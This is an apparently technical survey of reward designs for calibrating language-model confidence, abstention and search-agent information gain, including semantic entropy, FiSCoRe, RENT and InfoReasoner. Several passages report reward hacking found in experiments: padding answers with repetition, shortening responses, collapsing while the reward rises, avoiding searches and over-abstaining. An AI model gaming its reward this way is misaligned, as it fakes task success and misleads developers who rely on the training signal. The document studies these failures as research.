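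The model can avoid the variance by always writing the same number, and models tend to reuse a few numbers. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that models trained with GRPO, RLCR or a related method effectively used fewer than ten different values. On programming tasks, right and wrong answers often had the same stated confidence. However, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model used most of the range on HotpotQA.

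Fan and colleagues argue that changing the reward cannot remove these problems, because they come from sampling the confidence number as text. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens for "high" and "low" and computes the confidence from their relative probabilities. The confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly by following the slope of the squared error, instead of sampling numbers and reinforcing those that scored well. In their tests on mathematics and programming, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared.

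CREDO still needs a target for the confidence, but the true chance of being right can't be observed directly. Scoring a single answer as 1 or 0 gives an estimate of that chance that is correct on average but very noisy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore estimates the chance by sampling many answers to the same question and counting how many are right. Fan and colleagues' target combines each answer's outcome with the share of right answers in its group. Giving more weight to the group's share makes the target less noisy but pulls the confidences of right and wrong answers to the same question closer together.

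## Uncertainty read from repeated samples, used as a reward

Counting how many of a model's sampled answers are right requires an answer key. Samples still provide some information without one, because a model that is guessing tends to change its answer. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so at least two had to be wrong, whatever the true date was. Researchers have used such disagreement to teach models when to abstain, and some have used a model's certainty as the only reward.

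### Semantic entropy, step by step

A model that is equally likely to write "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain only about the wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which ignores such differences. In the paper's example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of the three texts is 1.36 bits, and merging the two answers that mean Paris lowers it to 0.47 bits.

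The method samples several answers to the same question and groups two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A small language model trained to recognize entailment classifies each pair. Its input includes the question along with each answer, because "Paris" alone doesn't entail anything. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its classifications by hand and found that 92.7% were correct for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, another set of questions.

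The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups. Kuhn and colleagues weighted each group by the model's probabilities for the answers in it. A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples, so it also works when those probabilities aren't available.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia. Six answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney, one means Melbourne and one means Perth. The semantic entropy is

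$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.57 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers meant Canberra, and 3.32 bits if they named ten different cities. If the answers weren't grouped by meaning, ten differently worded answers would also give 3.32 bits, even if they all meant Canberra.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. They designed the measure to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the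 right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes named G12D.

The grouping can separate answers that differ only in detail. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" doesn't entail the exact date, so the two answers go into separate groups. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the method wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation for this reason. If half the samples gave the date and half gave only the year, the entropy would be 1 bit even though no samples contradicted each other. A reward for low semantic entropy would therefore push a model towards one level of detail, but not necessarily the more informative one.

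### Fine-tuning a model to abstain

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, used semantic entropy to choose which questions a model should decline. They sampled ten varied answers to each question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and computed their semantic entropy. If the entropy was above a threshold, the training target was "I don't know the answer". Otherwise, the target was the model's usual answer, whether or not it was right. They then trained the model on these targets with supervised fine-tuning.

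Tjandra and colleagues tried nine thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25, just below the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats for ten samples. The answers about Australia's capital have an entropy of 1.09 nats, so the model would learn to decline that question at a threshold of 1.0 but to answer it at 1.25. They built the training data without an answer key, but they needed the correct answers to 500 validation questions to pick the threshold that worked best.

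Compared with R-Tuning and a variant that measures entropy over exact wordings, they report reductions in hallucination of up to 30.1% for sentence-length answers and 8.7% for short ones. A larger gain on sentences makes sense, because sentences leave more room for different wordings. But these figures don't come from a plain error rate. For a model that gives *C* right and *I* wrong answers to *D* questions, the measure is

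$$\sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D-C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

A perfect model scores 0, one that declines everything scores 0.71, and one that gets everything wrong scores 1. The measure also counts right answers lost to abstention, so a 30% reduction doesn't mean 30% fewer false statements.

### A reward for each sampled answer

Semantic entropy gives one number per question. In the Australian example, the answers that say Canberra and the one that says Perth all get 1.57 bits, although far more samples say Canberra. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) therefore score each answer by the size of its own group.

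Their method, FiSCoRe, uses GRPO with ten samples per question. In each sample, the model writes an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as abstaining. The confidence reward is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the group has at least 5 answers and the model writes "sure"} \\ 1 & \text{if the group has fewer than 5 answers and the model writes "unsure"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

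This reward would favour "sure" for the six Canberra answers and "unsure" for the other four. If five answers were Canberra and five were Sydney, it would favour "sure" for all ten, even though Canberra and Sydney can't both be right.

The confidence reward can't work alone because the model controls both the answers and the words "sure" and "unsure". It could earn the maximum by repeating one false answer and always writing "sure", or by giving ten unrelated answers and always writing "unsure". An and Xu therefore added an accuracy reward for matching the answer key, which has four times the weight of the confidence reward. They also added a smaller reward for following the required format. When they removed the accuracy reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model abstained on almost every question.

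Training used Pararel, a dataset of simple facts, and testing used Pararel and three other datasets. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for abstaining on the rest. A question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly. The table gives the scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Method | Pararel (training dataset) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
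|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples of "I don't know" | 63.2 | 44.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning with semantic entropy | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| GRPO with semantic entropy | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| FiSCoRe | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

FiSCoRe had the best score on the three unfamiliar datasets but not on Pararel. The score may undervalue FiSCoRe there because it gives no credit for questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model gets right. FiSCoRe raised the share of Pararel questions answered correctly from 48.8% to 59.4%.

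Fine-tuning with semantic entropy made the model decline to answer far too many questions outside its training dataset. The share of TriviaQA questions it answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 24.0%, compared with 61.7% for FiSCoRe. On Natural Questions, the share fell substantially even with FiSCoRe, from 37.1% to 21.7%.

The GRPO baseline with semantic entropy also beat the fine-tuned version on all three unfamiliar datasets, so part of FiSCoRe's advantage probably comes from reinforcement learning rather than from scoring each answer separately. An and Xu didn't compare FiSCoRe with a penalty for errors or a Brier score.

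### Entropy as a signal for help

*DEEPO* (Zhuang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses semantic entropy to decide when to help a model during training. When entropy is high, every answer in a group is often wrong, which gives GRPO no training signal. For a model that answers questions about images and videos, 12% of groups were entirely wrong in the tenth of questions with the lowest entropy, compared with 63% in the tenth with the highest.

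When entropy is above a threshold, DEEPO gives the model a hint, which is the start of a worked solution cut off before the answer, and the model continues from there. Among groups that received a hint after every answer had been wrong, 60% then produced at least one right answer. A separate component more strongly corrects tokens that the model wrote with high confidence in failed answers.

DEEPO scored 85.8 on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image, compared with 83.7 for ordinary GRPO. On VideoMMMU, a set of questions about videos, it scored 53.3 compared with 44.7. When Zhuang and colleagues instead gave hints on randomly chosen questions at the same rate, the scores were 85.1 and 51.4, so most of the improvement didn't depend on using entropy to choose the questions.

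### Certainty as the only reward

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained models with no answer key at all. Their method, RENT, rewards a response for having low entropy in its next-token probabilities. If $p_t$ is the distribution over possible tokens at position *t* of a response with *T* tokens, the reward is

$$R_{\text{RENT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

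Intuitor, another method from 2025, uses a reward called self-certainty. It measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution *U*, which gives every token the same probability:

$$R_{\text{Intuitor}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

Both rewards are higher when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token. Suppose there are only four tokens, and their probabilities change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. RENT's reward rises from −1.36 to −0.24 bits, and Intuitor's rises from 0.62 to 2.99 bits. RENT's reward can't exceed zero, while Intuitor's has no upper limit. Unlike semantic entropy, both rewards depend on the wording as well as the meaning.

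Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly trained models on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and tested them on the same questions. Only GSM8K had separate training and test sets. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions. The majority-vote reward is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for all others.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA |
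|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Correct format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 |
| Intuitor | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
| RENT | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

RENT improved accuracy more than a format reward or a random reward did on every benchmark except GSM8K, so its gains don't come only from better formatting. Its lead over the other certainty rewards depends heavily on AIME, which has just 30 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the majority-vote reward did as well as RENT on average.

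### Why certainty rewards sharpen existing preferences

A reward for certainty contains no new information about what is true, so any gain in accuracy has to come from what the model already knows. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain how this works in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the unsupervised kind has no answer key.) They start from the usual training objective, which maximizes reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

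Under a majority-vote reward, only the most common answer has *r* = 1. If its probability is *p*, the solution raises it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 2 and the model says Canberra 60% of the time, repeating the full update raises the probability to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real training steps move the probability in the same direction, but only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100% if the most common answer stays the same and each step makes it more likely. They extend the analysis to other certainty rewards, including RENT's and Intuitor's.

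The proof doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the model had said Sydney six times and Canberra twice, the same training would have made it more certain of Sydney and almost eliminated Canberra as an answer. If each question's training affected only that question, overall accuracy would approach the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

Grouping answers by meaning doesn't prevent this. EMPO, one of the methods He and colleagues review, rewards each answer with the share of samples in its semantic group. If ten samples fall into groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the rewards are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +0.81, −0.99, −1.44 and −1.44. If one of the single answers is right, it still gets the largest penalty.

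He et al. tested the theory by training a small Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 math problems, using the average log-probability of its tokens as the reward. On 22 problems, the model became more certain of its original answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Certainty rewards therefore help when a model tends to be more certain of its correct answers, but this relationship can change even within one model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability for the final answer could predict that it was right with reasoning off but wrong with reasoning on. Rewarding that probability with reasoning on would favour errors.

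### Early gains and later collapse

On about 17,000 math problems, the majority-vote reward at first worked as well as training with an answer key. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. varied the settings and tested five certainty rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

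The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which strongly favours short responses. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and about 0.00003 for a hundred. Models trained with this reward wrote very brief answers.

RENT's reward averages entropy instead, so a model can improve its score by adding predictable text. If a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 bits, adding 100 tokens of near-certain repetition lowers the average to about 0.25 bits. The models did fill their responses with repetition. Intuitor's reward and the majority vote declined more slowly and didn't collapse during the first pass through the data.

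Performance remained stable for all 600 steps when the training set had 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the model learned to raise its reward in ways that lowered its accuracy. The RENT experiments used 83 problems from AMC and 30 from AIME, so RENT's largest gains for Qwen2.5-7B came on training sets small enough to make this collapse unlikely.

One result seems to contradict the theory. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong, and training on them still improved accuracy on AIME and AMC. They also found that training on a wrong answer to one problem could correct the model's answer to another. Sharpening seems to carry over between problems, and it can help on a problem where the right answer is already likely even if it reinforces an error on another.

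These experiments used mathematics, where different lines of reasoning can lead to the same right answer. There is less reason to expect the most common guess at an obscure birthday to be right. A certainty reward would probably train DeepSeek-V3 to give a single date for Kalai's birthday. That date would most likely still be wrong, but you could no longer tell from repeated samples that it was a guess.

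Rewards based on agreement between samples also would not prevent over-abstention. If a model answered "I don't know" to every question, its samples would all match and it would receive the full majority-vote reward. Whether training ends in confident guesses or constant abstention depends on which response was most likely at the start.

In open-ended writing, certainty rewards can also remove content. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, rewarded models for the log-probability of their own text. At each point in a text, the most probable next token gets the highest reward, so the models drifted towards common, formulaic phrases, which the researchers call triviality bias.

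Their correction compares the model after fine-tuning on good writing, $\pi_s$, with the same model before it, $\pi_b$. For a token *y*, the corrected reward is

$$r(y) = \log \pi_s(y) + k\,(1-\pi_s(y))^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s(y)}{\pi_b(y)}$$

The last factor is positive for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and the factor before it reduces the bonus for tokens that are already almost certain. The constants *k* and λ control the size of the bonus and how quickly it shrinks. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model scored 83.1 on a test of long-form writing. Training with certainty alone raised the score to 84.5, while training with the corrected reward raised it to 86.3. These scores are other language models' ratings of writing quality, so they don't measure whether the text became more accurate.

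### Errors that never vary

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero semantic entropy. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model that answers "Sydney" ten times gets the same score as one that answers "Canberra" ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to detect consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy on four models and two datasets. They drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.82–0.92 for errors that varied between samples but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent errors. It can do worse than chance (0.5) because a right answer that varies slightly between samples looks less certain than an error that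 never varies.

Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. The errors that remain in larger models are therefore harder to find by looking for disagreement between samples.

Classifiers that read a model's internal activations detected these self-consistent errors better, but they also did worse on them than on errors that varied. For Llama 3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUROC was 0.79 for self-consistent errors and 0.92 for the rest. Adding a second model's activations on the same answer raised the 0.79 to 0.87. A second model can help because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

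Reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question agree. In the Australian example, the four wrong answers form six pairs, and only the Sydney pair agrees, so the chance is one in six. Turning reasoning on raised the average chance from 38% to 51% for Qwen3-8B on MATH500. The average rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks.

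Accuracy could explain part of this, since reasoning leaves fewer and harder problems on which the model makes errors. But the chance of agreement still rose in all nine comparisons that could be limited to problems on which both modes made at least two errors. Reasoning did reduce errors overall, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

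A reward based on agreement can miss an error that all the samples share and also train the model to express more confidence in it. Suppose all ten samples give the same wrong answer, eight with the word "sure" and two with "unsure". Under FiSCoRe, none of them earns the accuracy reward, but the eight "sure" samples earn the confidence reward. GRPO gives the "sure" samples an advantage of +0.5 and the "unsure" samples an advantage of −2, so training discourages the only sign of doubt.

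An and Xu avoided most such cases by removing questions with a semantic entropy below 1 before training, because low-entropy questions led the model to abstain too rarely. But the filter also means the model gets almost no training in abstaining when it always repeats the same answer. DEEPO has a similar gap, since low entropy never triggers a hint.

A penalty of 1 for each error, which requires an answer key, would have the opposite effect on the same ten samples. Each "unsure" would get an advantage of +2, and each confident error would get −0.5.

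## Rewards for information gained from evidence

Repeated samples can't expose an error that a model makes every time, but a document from outside the model might. A search agent is a language model that writes search queries, reads the documents it finds and then answers. Developers often train these agents with a binary reward for the final answer, so a precise search gets no credit if the agent then draws the wrong conclusion. The reward also gives no signal when every attempt in a GRPO group fails. In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that every attempt failed on about 58% of questions at the start of training and still on 10% at the end.

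A reward for information gain scores each search by how much its results reduce the agent's uncertainty about the answer.

### Realised and expected gain

The realised gain of a search is the fall in the answer's entropy after the agent reads the documents the search returned. The expected gain is the average realised gain over everything the search might return (the mutual information between the evidence and the answer), so an agent can estimate it before searching. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, trace the idea to Dennis Lindley's 1956 and Morris DeGroot's 1962 work on experiments.

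Suppose a reasoner is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes. A search has an 80% chance of returning a document that proves it and a 20% chance of returning one that leaves yes and no equally likely. The first document lowers the entropy from 0.47 bits to 0, and the second raises it to 1 bit. The realised gain is therefore either 0.47 or −0.53 bits, and the expected gain is

$$0.8 \times 0.47 - 0.2 \times 0.53 \approx 0.27 \text{ bits}$$

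The expected gain can't be negative for an ideal reasoner, which updates by Bayes' rule. The average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, equals its current probability (here, 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%). Because entropy is concave, the average entropy of the possible distributions after the search can't exceed the entropy of their average, which is the distribution before the search. The expected gain is zero only if no possible result would change the probabilities.

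A search can be worth making even if its realised gain turns out to be negative. The search in the example was worth making, although it increases uncertainty one time in five. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) points out that even a relevant passage can increase a model's uncertainty if its wording is vague or it makes several competing claims.

Language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. A model might become more confident after reading almost anything, or treat a false page as reliable.

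### How InfoReasoner scores a search

In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) turned realised gain into a training signal called InfoReasoner. For each search, the model answers the question 12 times from its own knowledge and 12 times with the retrieved documents. The method then groups the answers by meaning and adds up the probabilities in each group, as when computing semantic entropy.

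The paper considers two rewards. The first is the fall in semantic entropy:

$$R_{\text{entropy}} = H(\text{without documents}) - H(\text{with documents})$$

The second is the rise in the log-probability of the group *c*\* that matches the correct answer:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \log p(c^* \mid \text{with documents}) - \log p(c^* \mid \text{without documents})$$

Suppose A is the correct answer, and before the search the model assigns probabilities of 0.4 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.2 to C, which gives an entropy of 1.52 bits. A misleading page then changes these probabilities to 0.05, 0.95 and 0, which lowers the entropy to 0.29 bits. The first reward is +1.24 bits, although the model now assigns most of its probability to a false answer. The second is log<sub>2</sub>(0.05/0.4), or −3 bits.

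| Page | Before | After | Fall in entropy | Rise in log-probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | A 0.4, B 0.4, C 0.2 | A 0.05, B 0.95 | +1.24 bits | −3.00 bits |
| Helpful | A 0.4, B 0.4, C 0.2 | A 0.95, B 0.05 | +1.24 bits | +1.25 bits |
| Casts doubt on an error | A 0.1, B 0.9 | A 0.5, B 0.5 | −0.53 bits | +2.32 bits |

The entropy reward gives the misleading page and the helpful page the same score. It also penalizes the page in the last row, even though that page makes a model less sure of a false answer. For an ideal reasoner, both rewards average to the expected gain. They differ when the model's probabilities are unreliable, which is also when a reward against hallucination matters most.

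Hu and colleagues warn that the entropy version can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong, and they train on the second version. The developer must have a checked answer to every training question, but nobody has to label which documents are useful.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that misleading documents could make models give wrong answers to questions they could already answer correctly. Confidence in wrong answers rose with the share of misleading documents. In *LODESTAR* (2026), a model's entropy didn't reliably separate misleading passages from supporting ones for the same question. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests a reason why searching makes agents overconfident. A search engine usually returns something whether or not it answers the question, whereas faulty code often produces an error message.

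In one example from InfoReasoner's training data, the question was whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines, which they are. The search returned a page about "Instinct", a song by Crowded House, and the agent answered no. The search scored −0.915, so the probability of the correct answer fell by about 60% if the logarithm is natural. In another case, the agent found the right cast list for *The Hitman's Bodyguard* but still named the wrong actor. That search scored +0.808, whereas a reward based only on the final answer would have been zero.

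The full reward is 1 for a correct final answer, plus 0.6 times the average search score. The published algorithm compares each search's documents only with the question, so a second search that finds the same page scores as much as the first. Under the entropy definition of gain, the gains from successive searches add up to the total fall in entropy, and a repeated page would add nothing.

Scoring documents separately can also undervalue them. For the question of where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed, one document names the band as Buzzcocks and another says that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. Hu and colleagues found that the two documents together gave a larger gain than their separate gains combined.

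### Comparing real documents with random ones

Documents make a prompt longer as well as more informative, and the extra length can itself change a model's probabilities. IG-Search therefore compares the retrieved documents with random documents from searches on other questions. If *a*\* is the correct answer, the score is

$$\text{IG} = \log p(a^* \mid \text{real documents}) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \log p(a^* \mid \text{random documents}_j)$$

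Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this reward isn't strictly an information gain, because it depends only on the probability of the correct answer. Using no documents as the baseline worked no better than omitting the reward. InfoReasoner uses that baseline, so a similar bias may affect it, although it estimates the probabilities differently.

The method adds the score to the advantage of the tokens in the search query, and not to the rest of the output. It also modifies the score in several ways, and removing them shows how an agent can exploit or misread the reward:

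- **Penalties for bad searches.** A search that does worse than random documents gets only a tenth of its negative score. With the full penalty, the agent learned to avoid searching, and its searches per question fell steadily towards 1. With the reduced penalty, they settled at about 1.85. The full penalty gave an average accuracy of 39.1%, which is worse than the 40.3% without any reward for searching.
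- **Query length.** The method divides the score by the number of tokens in the query. Without this step, every token earned the full bonus and the agent wrote needlessly long queries.
- **Questions the model can already answer.** The method ignores scores between −0.5 and 0.5. When the agent looked up the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, it found a good page that mentioned 1887 as well as 1889. The extra date lowered the probability of the correct answer, 1889, from about 84% with random documents to 66%, so a well-chosen search scored −0.24.

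The trained agent averaged 1.3 searches on questions that need one fact and 2.4 on questions that combine several. AutoRefine, the method it builds on, averaged 2.0 and 2.3. Computing the score lengthened training by only 6.4%, because the model only assigns a probability to a known answer. InfoReasoner samples and groups new answers, which made training 1.9 times as long. Neither method adds computation after training.

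### Choosing which searches to continue

*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain to allocate computation during training. Its method, IGRPO, branches the agent's attempts at a question into a tree. At each stage, it extends a fixed number of branches, favouring those that have made the correct answer more likely.

Let *s* be the probability of the correct answer after a search (averaged over its tokens), and let IG be the change in *s* since the previous search. A branch has the value

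$$v = \frac{s + \text{IG}}{2}$$

and the method extends it with a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma v}$. Suppose the previous value of *s* was 0.2, and one search raises it to 0.6 while another lowers it to 0.1. The values are 0.5 and 0. With γ = 1, the first branch gets 62% of the extensions, and with γ = 5 it gets 92%.

A finished answer still gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, so the gain mostly affects which attempts the model learns from. However, branches that stop before reaching an answer receive their accumulated gain as a reward. Very strong selection did worse than γ = 1 on most datasets, perhaps because it allowed too few other approaches. IGRPO took 20% longer per training step than IGPO, an earlier method that uses the gain as a reward for each turn.

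Information gain can also correct another model's scores. In distillation, a teacher model scores what a student model writes, but its score for a search query may not reflect what the search returns. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) found that the teacher's score and the realised gain had opposite signs on about 43.7% of search turns.

### How much accuracy the gain adds

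All three methods used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and the same seven question-answering benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The rows aren't directly comparable because the training setups differed.

| Method | 3B, gain removed | 3B, full method | 3B, best rival | 7B, full method | 7B, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoReasoner | 29.9 | 34.6 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 36.9 |
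| IG-Search | 40.3 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 47.9 | 47.2 |
| IGRPO | 35.5 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 44.6 | 42.8 |

InfoReasoner's largest reported improvement is 5.4 points, for the 7-billion-parameter model over Search-R1, which rewards only the final answer. Its lead over the best rival at that size is 2.2 points. Weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on the information-gain reward gave accuracies of 32.7%, 31.5%, 34.6%, 30.4% and 32.0%. All of these beat the 29.9% without that reward, but the lack of a steady trend suggests random variation of a few points between runs, and the main results use 0.6, the weight that scored best on these same benchmarks.

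GiGPO, which compares actions that different attempts took from the same state, is the strongest competing method in both the IG-Search and IGRPO papers. The two papers report identical GiGPO scores on six of the seven benchmarks. On the seventh, Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, the 3-billion-parameter GiGPO model scores 64.1% in IG-Search's paper and 28.8% in IGRPO's. IG-Search's overall lead over GiGPO would grow from 0.9 to 6 points with the lower figure, and IGRPO would trail GiGPO by about 2 points with the higher one. The comparisons with the information gain removed are therefore better evidence that the signal helps.

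Simpler signals than information gain also help. Huang, Hou and colleagues (*Beyond Outcome Rewards*, 2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent for finding passages that contained the facts it needed. They measured accuracy with F1, the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Average F1 rose from 51.3 to 54.3 when the credit went to the query that found each passage, but only to 52.6 when the same credit was added to the reward for the whole attempt. Even a reward based on whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text improved on rewarding the final answer alone. Huang and colleagues didn't compare these signals with information gain, so some of information gain's benefit may come from giving credit to individual searches.

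### Whether the agent uses what it finds

An agent can retrieve a useful document and then ignore it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* that rewards for progress towards the correct answer don't detect this. An agent could settle on an answer from memory, search only to confirm it and still receive full credit.

After the agent searches and writes its next piece of reasoning and next query, CIPO computes the probability of that text twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with the model's access to them blocked. The reward is the difference in log-probability, averaged over tokens. If the agent would have written the same thing without the documents, the reward is near zero.

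This part of the reward is computed without the correct answer, but also without checking whether the documents are true. Suppose the agent in the misleading-page example next searches for more about B, and the page raised the probability of that query from 0.4 to 0.95. The total difference is +1.25 bits, so CIPO would reward the agent for following the page. CIPO's only protection against rewarding misleading evidence is that it also rewards a correct final answer.

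### Right, wrong and declined answers

The papers on information gain mostly measure accuracy rather than hallucination. InfoReasoner, IG-Search and IGRPO all report exact match, which counts both a false answer and "I don't know" as failures. Their rewards also score the two equally as finished answers, so they still favour guessing. Higher accuracy lowers the maximum possible share of false answers, but at 39.1% accuracy, about 61% of InfoReasoner's answers are still false or missing.

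Hu and colleagues also tested InfoReasoner on WebDetective, a benchmark of long searches that measures accuracy and two kinds of failure, "lead-astray" and "forget", for which lower scores are better. InfoReasoner was more accurate than Search-R1 (30.0% versus 26.5%) and had a lower lead-astray score (0.337 versus 0.364), but its forget score was higher (0.506 versus 0.483).

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, measured right, wrong and declined answers separately but didn't reward information gain. Their search agent received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an amount for abstaining that depended on the question. That amount was 1 − *p*<sup>0.2</sup>, where *p* is how often an earlier version of the agent had answered the question correctly, and it was adjusted when the agent declined more or fewer questions than expected. Before the adjustment,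 abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when *p* is below about 25%.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent as percentages of questions, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Credit for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Varies with the question | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

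The varying credit for abstaining removed almost seven wrong answers for every right answer lost. The fixed credit removed about as many wrong answers but lost nearly three times as many right ones. These agents had first learned to search from 5,000 examples written by a stronger model. Without this training, a fixed credit of only 0.05 led the agent to decline 99.9% of questions. A developer could combine a credit for abstaining with a reward for information gain, since the credit applies to the answer and the reward applies to the searches.

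### Asking the user

An agent can also reduce its uncertainty by asking the user what they mean. Expected gain is a natural guide here, because the agent has to choose a question before it knows the reply. If *Y* is the answer to the user's request, the best clarifying question *q* is the one with the highest

$$H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{reply}}\left[H(Y \mid q, \text{reply})\right]$$

Suppose a user asks who won the 2023 World Cup. The model assigns a probability of 50% to the women's football tournament, which Spain won, and 25% each to the men's rugby and cricket tournaments, which South Africa and Australia won. The entropy is 1.5 bits. The answer to "Which sport?" would identify the tournament, so the question's expected gain is 1.5 bits. "Men's or women's?" has an expected gain of 1 bit, because half the time the answer would leave rugby and cricket equally likely. "Would you like the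 score as well?" has an expected gain of zero.

High entropy justifies a clarifying question only if the user's answer could reduce it. If the user clearly means rugby but the model is unsure whether South Africa or New Zealand won, a search would help but a clarification wouldn't. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe 2024 work by Hou and colleagues, who found that measuring the uncertainty a clarification could remove was a better way to identify ambiguous questions than measuring total uncertainty.

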